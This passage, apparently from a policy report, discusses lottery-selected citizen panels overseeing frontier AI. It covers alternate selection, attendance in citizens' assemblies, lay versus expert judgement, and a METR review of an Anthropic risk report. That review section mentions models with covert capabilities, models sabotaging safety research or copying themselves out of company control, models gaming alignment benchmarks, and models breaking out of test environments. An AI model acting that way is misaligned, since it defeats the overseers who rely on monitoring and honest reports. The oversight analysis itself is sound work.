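### Alternates in practice

Organisers choose alternates in advance because most dropouts happen too late to recruit anyone new. Some organisations draw a second panel with the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. Others draw a larger panel, with extra seats for the groups they expect to lose.

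Ontario's organisers drew two alternates of the same gender for each of the 103 members, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. In British Columbia, substitutes came from the same electoral district as the members they replaced. Both rules match substitutes to members on one characteristic and leave the rest to chance. Under Ontario's rule, a retired male lawyer could replace a young man who left school at 16.

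A full second panel avoids this problem but wastes money, since it would need 40 alternates in the invented example. If members drop out independently of each other, five alternates with little schooling would be enough to replace dropouts from that group of ten 95% of the time, and six would be enough for the other 30 members 97% of the time. Together, these 11 alternates could fully restore the panel in about 93% of cases. If organisers instead made the 11 a small copy of the panel, only about three would have little schooling, and more than three of the ten members with little schooling would leave about 35% of the time.

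### Estimating who will leave

Real panels have many quotas at once, and one alternate can fill gaps in several of them, so this arithmetic soon becomes too hard to do by hand. Assos and colleagues' method does it in four steps:

1. Estimate each member's chance of dropping out from the records of past assemblies. The model is the one that Flanigan and colleagues used to estimate who volunteers.
2. Toss a weighted coin for each member to produce one possible set of dropouts, and repeat this 300 times.
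3. For a given group of alternates, find the best replacements for each set of dropouts, and measure how far the repaired panel still is from its quotas.
4. Use an integer-programming solver to find the group of alternates for which this distance is smallest on average.

The distance is the sum, over all groups, of the number of seats by which the panel misses a group's quota, divided by that group's maximum. If a group should have exactly ten seats and ends up with nine, that adds 0.1. Assos and colleagues prove that if organisers instead consider only whether the panel meets every quota, a tiny error in the estimated dropout probabilities can lead to useless alternates. For example, if the records suggest that men drop out slightly more often than women but the reverse is true, this method might choose only male alternates and fail whenever a woman left.

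The researchers compared the method with two simpler rules on three American panels. One rule chose alternates who formed a scaled-down copy of the panel, and the other chose the closest match for each of the members most likely to leave. They also ran the method with the same dropout probability for everyone, which shows how much the individual estimates contribute.

The first test used dropout probabilities estimated from two panels and checked the alternates against the people who had dropped out of the third. The two simple rules mostly did worst. The full method did best on one panel, the only one for which the estimates were accurate, and the version with equal probabilities did best on the other two. One of those two lost only a single member, so its result is weak evidence about any method. With only three panels, the safest conclusion is that considering all the quotas together helped,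 while predicting who would leave helped only when the predictions were good.

The second test assumed that the estimated probabilities were correct and simulated many sets of dropouts. The full method needed half as many alternates as panel members, or 50 for a panel of 100, to do as well as if organisers could pick replacements from the entire pool after seeing who had left. The method was bound to do well in this test because it minimises exactly what the simulation measured. The number of alternates is still informative, because the simpler rules did worse with the same number.

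The researchers then tested the effect of wrong estimates by shifting each probability at random, while allowing only six alternates. On one panel, using the estimates was better than ignoring them until the errors reached about 40 percentage points, and on another until they reached more than 60. On the third, the estimates made no difference when they were right and did modest harm when they were very wrong. These errors were random, but real ones may all go the same way, for example if the records come from one-day events and the new panel serves for two years.

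Choosing the best alternates also weakens the lottery. The program always picks the same people from a given pool, or people with identical characteristics, so some volunteers may have no chance of becoming an alternate while others are certain to. Assos and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to some groups and could give volunteers a new reason to lie. They suggest a lottery among several groups of alternates that are nearly as good as the best one. An oversight panel for AI should use such a lottery, because otherwise a company that knew the pool could work out who the alternates would be.

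### Dropout as an opponent's move

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, doubt that organisers can know dropout probabilities well enough to rely on them. An assembly's subject, a communication failure or bad weather can change the rates for one event, and may keep many members at home at once. They therefore assume that an opponent who wants to spoil the panel chooses who drops out. Organisers draw a panel large enough to withstand those dropouts and don't use alternates.

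The opponent can raise or lower each person's estimated chance of dropping out by up to a set amount, γ, but can't change the expected number of dropouts in the pool. In a simplified version of the invented example, if γ is 10 percentage points, the opponent can raise the dropout rate among people with little schooling from 30% to 40% and lower it among the others from 10% to about 7%. Six members still leave on average, but four of them now have little schooling, and that group's share of the panel falls to about 18%.

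Under the higher dropout estimate, organisers would have to seat 17 such people at the start to keep ten. The original estimate of 30% calls for only 14. If the original estimate turns out to be right, 12 of the 17 stay, two more than needed.

The program gives every volunteer a provisional selection probability, finds the dropout rates that would do the most damage, adjusts the probabilities to limit that damage, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then draws a panel using each volunteer's average probability. Organisers can set a minimum and a maximum for anyone's chance of selection, which they cannot do with Assos and colleagues' method.

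Gambhir and colleagues tried this on data from six Australian assemblies. They estimated dropout from age and gender alone, and the average rate for the volunteers ranged from 12% to 21%. The next table compares the expected panel size after dropout under their method and a version of Assos and colleagues' method that draws a whole panel. In both cases the opponent could shift each dropout probability by up to 15 percentage points.

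| Assembly | Volunteers | Average estimated dropout | Target size | Size after dropout, Gambhir and colleagues | Size after dropout, Assos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 11.6% | 51 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 125 | 14.3% | 52 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 12.4% | 41 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 290 | 18.7% | 50 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 518 | 21.2% | 47 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 427 | 13.3% | 49 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

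The newer method came closer to the target size in five assemblies, but in the first it fell more than four members short, while the older method was almost exact. Both overshot badly in the sixth, which had the most quotas. The programs treat size as one more quota and will miss the target if that helps meet the others.

The researchers varied both γ, the size of the errors they prepared for, and the actual size of the errors. The panel came closest to its quotas when the two matched. Otherwise, overestimating the errors generally left the panel further from its quotas than underestimating them. Organisers with reasonable estimates should therefore prepare for modest errors rather than the worst case.

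Letting selection probabilities range freely from 0 to 100%, instead of keeping them nearly equal, reduced the worst quota miss by 30% to 80% of the group's maximum number of seats. For a group with at most ten seats, that is three to eight seats. Some of the larger miss under near-equal chances is unrelated to dropout, because a draw with equal chances also reproduces the skew in who volunteers. The older method went to the opposite extreme, giving some volunteers no chance of a seat and making others certain of one in all six assemblies.

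Two weaknesses limit what organisers can learn from these tests. First, the trade-off figures come from a theoretical panel on which someone can hold a fraction of a seat. Converting it to a panel of whole people increased the quota misses, most of all where quotas were small or tight. Second, the theory covers members who drop out together, but the exact calculation was impractical, so the opponent in the tests could only change individual members' dropout probabilities. Nobody has yet shown how well the method copes when a single event, such as a snowstorm, keeps many members away.

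### Attendance over many months

The OECD found that deliberative processes lasted on average 3.7 full meeting days spread over 6.6 weeks. Members can usually manage that. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the citizens jury* reports that 30 people committed to take part in a jury on assisted dying in England, and 28 voted on the final day. The other two were ill.

The Irish assembly of 2016–18, which considered abortion and four other subjects, is the best-documented longer case. It had 99 seats for ordinary citizens and met on 11 weekends. The table uses the attendance figures from *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018).

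| Weekend | Subject | New members | Members | Present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Abortion | 11 | 98 | 76 | 78% |
| January 2017 | Abortion | 4 | 99 | 81 | 82% |
| February 2017 | Abortion | 9 | 99 | 89 | 90% |
| March 2017 | Abortion | 0 | 96 | 86 | 90% |
| April 2017 | Abortion | 0 | 95 | 92 | 97% |
| June 2017 | Ageing | 7 | 98 | 73 | 74% |
| July 2017 | Ageing | 6 | 99 | 80 | 81% |
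| September–October 2017 | Climate change | 1 | 98 | 83 | 85% |
| November 2017 | Climate change | 2 | 95 | 80 | 84% |
| January 2018 | Referendums | 13 | 99 | 87 | 88% |
| April 2018 | Fixed-term parliaments | 0 | 91 | 73 | 80% |

On an average weekend, 84% of the members attended. Attendance rose as the vote on abortion approached, then fell by more than 20 percentage points as soon as the subject changed. The public also showed far more interest in abortion, sending the assembly about 12,200 submissions on it and eight on fixed-term parliaments. An AI panel would also have dull periods, and few people would be as willing to give up a weekend to read a routine quarterly risk summary as to decide a famous dispute.

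In all, 152 people held the 99 seats. According to Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, 53 members were replaced, 20 of whom had never attended a meeting. Most who withdrew gave personal reasons, such as a change of job or their own or a relative's illness.

Most of the early dropouts had never attended, but most of the later ones had. An earlier count, in The Irish Times' *Who exactly are the citizens in the Citizens' Assembly?*, found that 17 of the first 24 members to be replaced had never attended, while the other seven had attended and then left. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 29 members replaced after February 2017, of whom three had never attended.

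Farrell and colleagues blame the dropouts on the length of the process and the lack of payment for members' time, which the assembly's chair also criticised. They doubt that dissatisfaction was to blame, because members rated the discussions highly after every weekend. But only people who were present filled in those surveys, and the 13 members the researchers interviewed had all stayed until the final two weekends. Neither group would have included someone who quit because the meetings were tedious.

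The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform was shorter than Ireland's assembly, but it also lost hardly anybody. Its members worked for eleven months, according to the assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004). Its *How members were selected* records that, of 158 people, five withdrew and one died soon after the draw. The government later added two Aboriginal members, and only one of the resulting 160 resigned.

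One likely reason is that candidates had to attend a meeting before the final draw. Organisers explained the workload, pay and schedule, and each candidate had to say publicly whether they were still interested. People who would have been no-shows in Ireland had probably dropped out before they could be given a seat. The meeting also makes the pool more self-selected, since it puts off people with little spare time or confidence. It's probably still worthwhile for a panel that will spend two years reading technical reports, if organisers keep the quotas and send enough invitations.

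Interruptions seem to cause fewer dropouts than one might expect. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* reports that retention was high when the assembly moved online after a long gap between its fourth and fifth weekends, and credits the organisers' efforts to support members. Ireland's next Citizens' Assembly had to postpone several months of meetings because of Covid, and its website says that a limited number of members had to leave.

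Paris has a permanent assembly of 100 members, but its records are patchy. The first cohort worked from November 2021 to March 2023 (Ville de Paris, *L’Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions*, 2023). The minutes of the meeting where the assembly presented its recommendations to the mayor list only 33 members present (Ville de Paris, *Séance plénière du 10 décembre 2022*, 2023). If all 100 seats were still filled, that is less than half the share that came to Ireland's worst-attended weekend. However, the figure covers a single meeting and doesn't distinguish members who had resigned from those who were absent that day. The second cohort served for about a year, from July 2023 to June 2024 (Ville de Paris, *Appel à volontariat*, 2024). The city may have shortened the term because people were leaving, or for other reasons.

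### Whether first-day results hold for a two-year term

The selection methods of Assos and Gambhir and their colleagues address only the seats that are empty when a panel convenes. A standing panel has the same problem each time new members join, and the methods should work there too. Later departures differ from these initial vacancies in three ways.

First-day absences and later dropouts have different causes. A cancelled babysitter can make someone miss the first day, but over two years people also move house, change jobs, have children or fall seriously ill. Poorer members may still leave more often, but the effect of age is harder to guess, because younger people move more and older people are ill more often. The Irish figures don't break attendance down by age or education, so they can't show which of these groups leave more often.

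After a year together, members also know each other, so one person's departure may affect another's. Assos and colleagues assume it doesn't, since panel members are strangers before the first day. If a company ignored the panel's advice, or a government tried to interfere with it, a dozen members might resign in the same week. They might also be the members most critical of AI companies, in which case their departure would shift the panel's opinions more than the same number of random absences. Gambhir and colleagues' theory allows for such joint departures, but a method that relies on a larger initial panel can't add anyone afterwards. They acknowledge that alternates are the more powerful tool, because organisers can see who has left before choosing replacements.

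Replacements become harder to use as the work goes on. After February 2017, the Irish chair stopped replacing members until the assembly had finished with abortion, because newcomers would have missed too much complex material. The recruiters signed up 99 substitutes at the start but still had to find more people later, presumably because many were no longer available or didn't fit the quotas. Seven people who joined for the January 2018 weekend turned out to have been recruited improperly. The assembly removed them, but some close votes from that weekend became uncertain. A disputed vote on whether a company had broken its safety promises would be much more damaging, so an AI panel should draw its replacements as publicly as its first members.

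The long assemblies give a rough range for the number of replacements. In the 11 months after February 2017, Ireland replaced 26 members who had attended at least once, or about 29 a year for every 100 seats. If that rate held, about 55 of 100 original members would remain after two years. A panel of 100 with two-year terms would need about 79 new members a year, instead of the 50 it would need if no one left early. At British Columbia's rate, it would need about 51. An AI panel would presumably pay its members, as British Columbia did, but they would have to serve more than twice as long, so the number could fall anywhere between 51 and 79.

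Absence matters as well as resignation, especially for reviewing safety reports. At the Irish average attendance of 84%, a member has about a 71% chance of attending both of any two meetings, if absences are independent. If a panel compared a spring report with an autumn one, almost three in ten members would have missed at least one of the two meetings. Absence would probably be a bigger problem for decisions on releasing a model, because the Irish weekends were mostly about a month apart and members could plan for them, while a company might give a panel only a few days' notice. It would be less of a problem for setting the acceptable level of risk, because organisers can fit that into a few weekends, as the Irish assembly did with abortion.

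Staggered terms would help with continuity. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) describes a permanent council of 24 in the German-speaking part of Belgium that replaces eight members every six months. An AI panel with a similar rotation could draw each new group six months early and use its members as alternates while they trained. These alternates would already know the current cases when they took over a seat, and organisers would not have to pay a separate reserve that might never serve. This would work only if each new group were varied enough to replace whoever left, so organisers would need to draw more people than there were seats due to fall vacant, with extra places for the kinds of people who drop out most.

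## Experiments and arguments on lay judgement and expertise

Few members of a panel chosen by lottery will ever have trained or tested an AI model. Some critics think this disqualifies them. Defenders reply that a varied group can reason better than a group of specialists, or that members can learn what they need from briefings.

### The chance of drawing an expert

Suppose one adult in 1,000 has technical training relevant to frontier AI. A uniform draw of 100 adults would include at least one of them only 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The panel would need 693 members for an even chance of including one and 2,995 for a 95% chance. If trained people accepted invitations five times as often as everyone else, they would make up 0.5% of the pool, and a draw of 100 without quotas would include at least one 39% of the time. That person would probably know only part of the subject, since someone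 who trains models may know nothing about biological weapons.

Organisers could instead reserve seats for people with technical training, but this would reduce everyone else's chance of selection. If they reserved ten of the 100 seats, a group that makes up 20% of the remaining population would get 18 seats instead of 20. If one adult in 1,000 had the training, each trained adult would be 111 times as likely to be selected as any other adult. Reserving a single seat would have a much smaller effect, but nobody else on the panel could tell when its occupant was wrong. Many of the people who qualified would also have worked for the companies under review, or would hope to.

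### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group of varied problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. Page later compared the certainty of this result to that of 1 + 1 = 2. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* lists NASA and a brief to the US Supreme Court among the places the result has reached, and notes that Landemore and others use it in a wider case against expertise. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore illustrates the idea with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which jurors pool small observations, about a witness's limp or the way people hold a switchblade, that no single juror could have put together.

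Hong and Page support their case partly with a computer simulation, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated and described in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). It uses 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value. An "agent" is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20, so there are 6,840 possible agents. The agent 12, 4, 13 checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for 4 places, then 13, then 12 again, and so on. It stops when three checks in a row find nothing better. Hong and Page ranked the agents by the average value they reached. A group of ten agents picked at random did better than a group of the ten best.

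Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

- no agent ever moves to a worse point;
- every agent sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best point;
- at every other point, at least one agent can find an improvement;
- one agent is better on average than all the others;
- several copies of an agent do no better than one copy.

Thompson shows that Hong and Page's theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. Suppose a group is chosen from six agents by throwing a die 50 times. The chance that all six appear is 99.9%, and by assumption the six together always reach the best point. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and the best 50 agents are kept, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same agent, which sometimes gets stuck before reaching that point. The random group does better only because the "best" group is made up of identical agents, and nobody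 can hire 50 copies of one person. Thompson also found that the theorem as Hong and Page stated it is false without the added assumption that no two points have the same value.

The simulation has no clones, so Thompson tested whether diversity explained its result. Hong and Page scored the diversity of each pair of agents from 0 to 3, by the number of positions in which their lists differ. A group of ten has 45 pairs, so it can score at most 135. In one run, the random group scored 131 and the group of the best agents scored 120. But groups with the maximum diversity score performed worse than the median of 200 random groups, which suggests that randomness helped more than diversity did.

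*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and says they show little appreciation of how social scientists use mathematics. It accepts, however, that the point about randomisation matters for theories of democracy, which advocates of sortition might welcome because they also want to choose people at random. But the simulation draws from a population in which everyone follows a sensible search procedure, and it uses a landscape where the value of one point gives no clue to the value of the next. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* repeated the contest on less random landscapes, where skill carries over from one part of the problem to another, and there the best agents could beat the random group.

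Even if the theorem were sound, it would not apply to an oversight panel. In the theorem, agents never make the group's answer worse, but a confident member can talk a panel into a mistake. Some agent can also always improve on any answer that isn't the best, which a panel without technical knowledge can't count on. And all the agents agree on which answers are better, while people deciding how much risk to accept usually don't. A varied panel is still the right kind of body for that decision because its members share the consequences, rather than because they are better at search.

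The philosopher Jason Brennan, who debated Landemore in their joint book *Debating Democracy* (2021), argues for giving more power to the knowledgeable. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he starts with the example of a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts someone. Few people think the defendant has a duty to accept the verdict. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions, made in good faith, whenever the stakes are high, and that mass electorates often violate this right. Voters have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never changes the result.

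That reason is much weaker for a panel. If everyone votes at random, with either option equally likely, a member of a panel of 101 has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, compared with about 0.008% for a voter in an electorate of 100 million. Panel members also get time, pay and briefings. But Brennan's principle still applies to them, and it requires competence at the particular task. A panel could be competent to set an acceptable level of risk but not to interpret a safety report.

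### Learning and opinion change in deliberative polls

The best-controlled evidence on the effects of briefings comes from deliberative polls, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers interview a random sample and invite its members to a weekend event. Participants get briefing papers that set out competing arguments, talk in small moderated groups and question experts from different sides. They then answer the same questions again, without having to reach agreement.

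In the first national deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, 301 people discussed crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Participants also answered more factual questions correctly at the end. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as that week's news, so later polls added control groups.

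*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports on an event in September 2019 where more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. The control group did not shift in the same way, so the event must have caused most of the change. The effect could have come from the papers, the experts, the conversations with strangers, or just paying attention to politics for four days.

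A poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut separated these influences better. Participants discussed the expansion of the local airport, which residents had argued about for years, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, which few had considered. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue first, and surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so each half served as a control group for the other. Everyone had received the papers and made the trip, so any difference between the halves came from the discussions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing and only a slight one on opinions about the airport.

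An AI panel would face some subjects on which members already have opinions and others on which they have none. Many Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and a weekend of discussion may not change their minds. Hardly anyone has a view on how often an auditor should test a model for hidden abilities, so members' opinions on that would depend heavily on what they heard on the panel.

The gains in knowledge are real, but they are a limited guide to how well people would oversee AI, because the questionnaires test facts that the briefings covered. Someone could get every answer right and still not notice what a safety report had left out.

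### Who briefs the members

In March 2021, an online panel discussed Finland's Covid restrictions. Leino, Kulha and colleagues (2022), in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, used the panel to test whether the experts' fields and the order of the hearings affected how members' views developed. Neither had a systematic effect.

That is reassuring for organisers who worry about whether the lawyer or the doctor should speak first, but it is weaker evidence about one-sided briefings. The Finnish experts had no product to defend, and after a year of the pandemic members could check what they heard against their own experience. AI panel members have no such experience of an unreleased model, and the people who know it best work for the company that wants to sell it.

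Organisers could invite rival briefers. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose randomly selected assemblies that would hear from several stakeholders before deciding whether, and on what conditions, to consent to uses of people's data such as AI training. They have not yet tested the idea. A fair hearing on a safety report would need at least the company, an evaluator the company had not chosen, and someone assigned to argue that the model was dangerous.

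### Jurors and complex evidence

Courts have long asked randomly chosen people to judge technical disputes, so trials are the nearest large body of evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. Judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and juries 67%, so the two would have agreed 61% of the time even if both had decided at random at those rates. Disagreement was no more common in the cases the judges rated as difficult. Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors' values influenced verdicts mainly when the evidence was close.

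Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod collected ratings from judges, lawyers and jurors in 160 trials in 33 states to test whether judges and juries disagree more often as trials become more complex. In 1994 they reported no sign that they do. Agreement between a judge and jury doesn't show that either is right, though, because a judge in a case about toxic chemicals is usually a layperson too and could make the same error.

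A laboratory experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), gives more reason for concern. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether an industrial chemical had made a worker ill. The experiment varied how technical the expert's language was and how impressive the expert's credentials were. Jurors judged the argument itself when they could understand it, and credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was hard to follow.

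Members of an AI panel would probably also lean on reputation, especially when reading the most technical parts of a safety report. Plain language would therefore help them judge the claims themselves. A panel could refuse to vote on any claim until an adviser had explained it in terms that members could repeat back correctly. Jurors in most trials can't do that. They also decide only one case, while panel members could learn over two years which witnesses had been right.

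### Ways to combine lay members and experts

Organisers have several ways to add expertise, and they can use more than one at once.

| Arrangement | Seats taken from lay members | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert witnesses | None | Members can hear opposing sides | Members must know what to ask, and the witnesses leave |
| Permanent technical staff | None | Staff remember earlier reports | Staff outlast the members and can steer them |
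| Mixed membership | One for each expert | Expertise is present in every discussion | Other members may defer |
| Separate expert and lay chambers | None | Each decides what it is suited to decide | The expert chamber frames the question |

Witnesses suit a short process on a question with known sides. A panel that reads safety reports every quarter also needs someone who remembers the previous reports, which makes permanent staff almost unavoidable. Members who change every two years may end up approving whatever the staff drafted. The panel should be able to hire and dismiss its staff, and the staff should not come on loan from AI companies.

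Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which sat from 2012 to 2014, is the best-known test of mixed membership. It had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. 79% of its members voted to recommend marriage equality, which Irish voters approved in a 2015 referendum with 62% in favour. Farrell and colleagues studied whether the politicians dominated the convention and found that including them made little difference, apart from a slight liberal bias.

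The politicians brought a link to parliament more than technical knowledge, and any citizen could disagree with them about marriage, but an engineer who tells 99 other members that a test is reliable is harder to contradict. The Irish result is therefore stronger evidence for giving seats to people with power over what happens next, such as legislators, than for giving them to AI specialists.

Separate chambers keep lay members and experts from overruling each other on the wrong subject, but they need a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the lay chamber has set a limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The expert chamber's best guess for a new model is one in 20,000, which is within the limit, but it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from one in 500,000 to one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Whether a company must meet the limit on the best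 guess or on the worst plausible one depends on who should bear the risk of not knowing the true figure. Lay members can decide that as well as anyone, and if they don't, the experts will decide it without saying so.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, shows how these questions look in practice. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of July 15, including one it did not plan to release. METR reviewed the report's longest argument, which concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning a model that causes serious harm on purpose.

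Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to pursue a harmful aim without leaving visible traces. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from other misalignment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Together the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it only "low" because it was unsure of them.

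In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

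The next table sorts the questions this raises. The classification is a judgement, and two rows belong on both sides.

| Question | Type | What lay members need |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models have strong covert capabilities? | Fact | Test results from evaluators |
| Would monitoring catch a model that misbehaved? | Fact | An evaluator who has seen the unpublished examples |
| Could severe misalignment have escaped notice? | Fact | Evaluators with different methods, since none is settled |
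| Has the company considered enough ways for things to go wrong? | Both | Experts on what is possible; members' own view of which harms count |
| Is a given piece of model behaviour misaligned? | Both | Experts on what the model did; members' own view of whether it was objectionable |
| Is a "low" risk acceptable in return for the benefits? | Acceptable risk | A plain estimate of both |
| How strong must the evidence be before the company may carry on? | Acceptable risk | A plain account of what nobody knows |
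| What must change before a more capable model arrives? | Acceptable risk | The reason the present risk is low |

A panel would have to rely on METR or a similar evaluator for questions of fact, because discussion among 100 people can't reveal whether a model can hide its reasoning. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer. When methods are this immature, an evaluator's conclusion depends a good deal on personal judgement, and a panel that hears only one evaluator adopts that judgement along with the facts.

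Lay people can help decide which dangers belong on a list of AI risks. Anthropic's report names eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz objects that the list leaves out harm a model does incidentally while pursuing some other goal, and finds it odd that the report does not treat cyberattacks as a core threat. Only specialists can say how likely such an attack is, but a nurse whose hospital has lost its computers can also judge whether it would be bad enough to count.

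Anthropic's definition of misalignment also lends itself to lay judgement. It covers any processing in a model that could affect its output and that a "reasonable person" with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Courts give juries a similar standard. Full understanding is the difficult part, because Anthropic acknowledges that it may require tools that don't exist yet.

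Lay members are entitled to disagree with the experts on the last three questions. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but METR's reason becomes weaker each time a model improves. A panel could accept the risk of the July models and still require better monitoring before Anthropic trained a stronger one. Members would only need to understand that the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, and most adults could understand that.

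Anthropic has an early warning threshold for when AI speeds up the company's research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz thinks a company should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, but expects companies to rewrite it instead. A lay panel, which would have no product launch to protect, could set the threshold and decide beforehand what crossing it must trigger.

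### Information from the company under review

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Readers have to trust, as METR did, that the internal report is complete.

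METR then got much more access to study how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but published much less of the evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the evidence it could not discuss. A panel limited to the published text would know METR's conclusions and what evidence was missing, but could not check whether that evidence supported the conclusions.

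Lay people could easily have used some of the missing detail. The public version of Anthropic's August report said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A panel would need to see both versions to ask whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was the most helpful description, but it would need no technical training, and a retired bookkeeper might ask sooner than an engineer.

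Evaluators' opinions of the same company also vary from one report to the next. METR (2026) thought the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A panel whose members serve overlapping terms could compare that verdict with later ones and ask what had changed.

Companies may also be wrong about themselves. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins from test environments only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. A right to see documents would not have exposed the break-ins earlier, because no document recorded them. Finding them required access to the raw logs and a reason to search them.

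Three powers would make the panel less dependent on the evaluator without requiring its members to become engineers. The panel could choose the evaluator, require it to list everything it requested but did not receive, and send it back to investigate a question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can in effect already do the last of these, because it has authority to request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used this authority.

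### AI assistants and persuasion

Members who receive a 186-page report will be tempted to ask a chatbot to explain it. That could help a great deal, especially people with little schooling or time, and it might narrow the gap between them and the graduates on the panel. But members would then be relying on a product of the industry under review to understand the evidence.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company that wanted to influence a panel could therefore use AI instead of a skilled lobbyist.

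Covert persuasion by chatbots seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot. If those effects carried over directly into votes on an evenly split panel of 100, the covert chatbot would change one vote and the open one could change 21.

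The small figure is less reassuring for a panel, whose members would serve for two years, about 13 times as long as the experiment lasted, and would have weaker opinions about model evaluations than about economic policy. The New Haven poll suggests that weak opinions change more. Neither experiment measured how much a chatbot can mislead people without arguing, by giving a report's failed test one line in a summary and the successful tests a page.

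Undue influence is harder to define. Researchers treat a 39-point change among Republicans in a deliberative poll as learning, but a 21-point change in a persuasion experiment as a warning. The size of the change can't distinguish learning from undue influence. The poll's participants heard competing arguments from people who could answer each other, while the experiment's participants heard one side from a chatbot that never tired of arguing.

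Anthropic had Claude assess the company's case on misalignment and published the result in its report, which serves as a small test of an AI reviewer. According to Mowshowitz, Claude questioned one of the company's reassurances about its alignment tests, and he shared that worry. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and Anthropic chose the model, the task and whether to publish.

A panel could borrow the safeguards that make deliberative polls credible. Its staff could give every member the same summaries, prepared with models from at least two competing developers and checked against the original documents. They could also use one model to write objections to the other's conclusions. Confidential reports would have to stay on machines the panel controls, so in practice staff would need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are some months behind the best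 commercial models, but they would be good enough to explain a safety report. Staff could also keep the logs, so that if the panel's opinion shifted sharply, they could check what members had read just before.

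## Case reports: assemblies on technical policy questions

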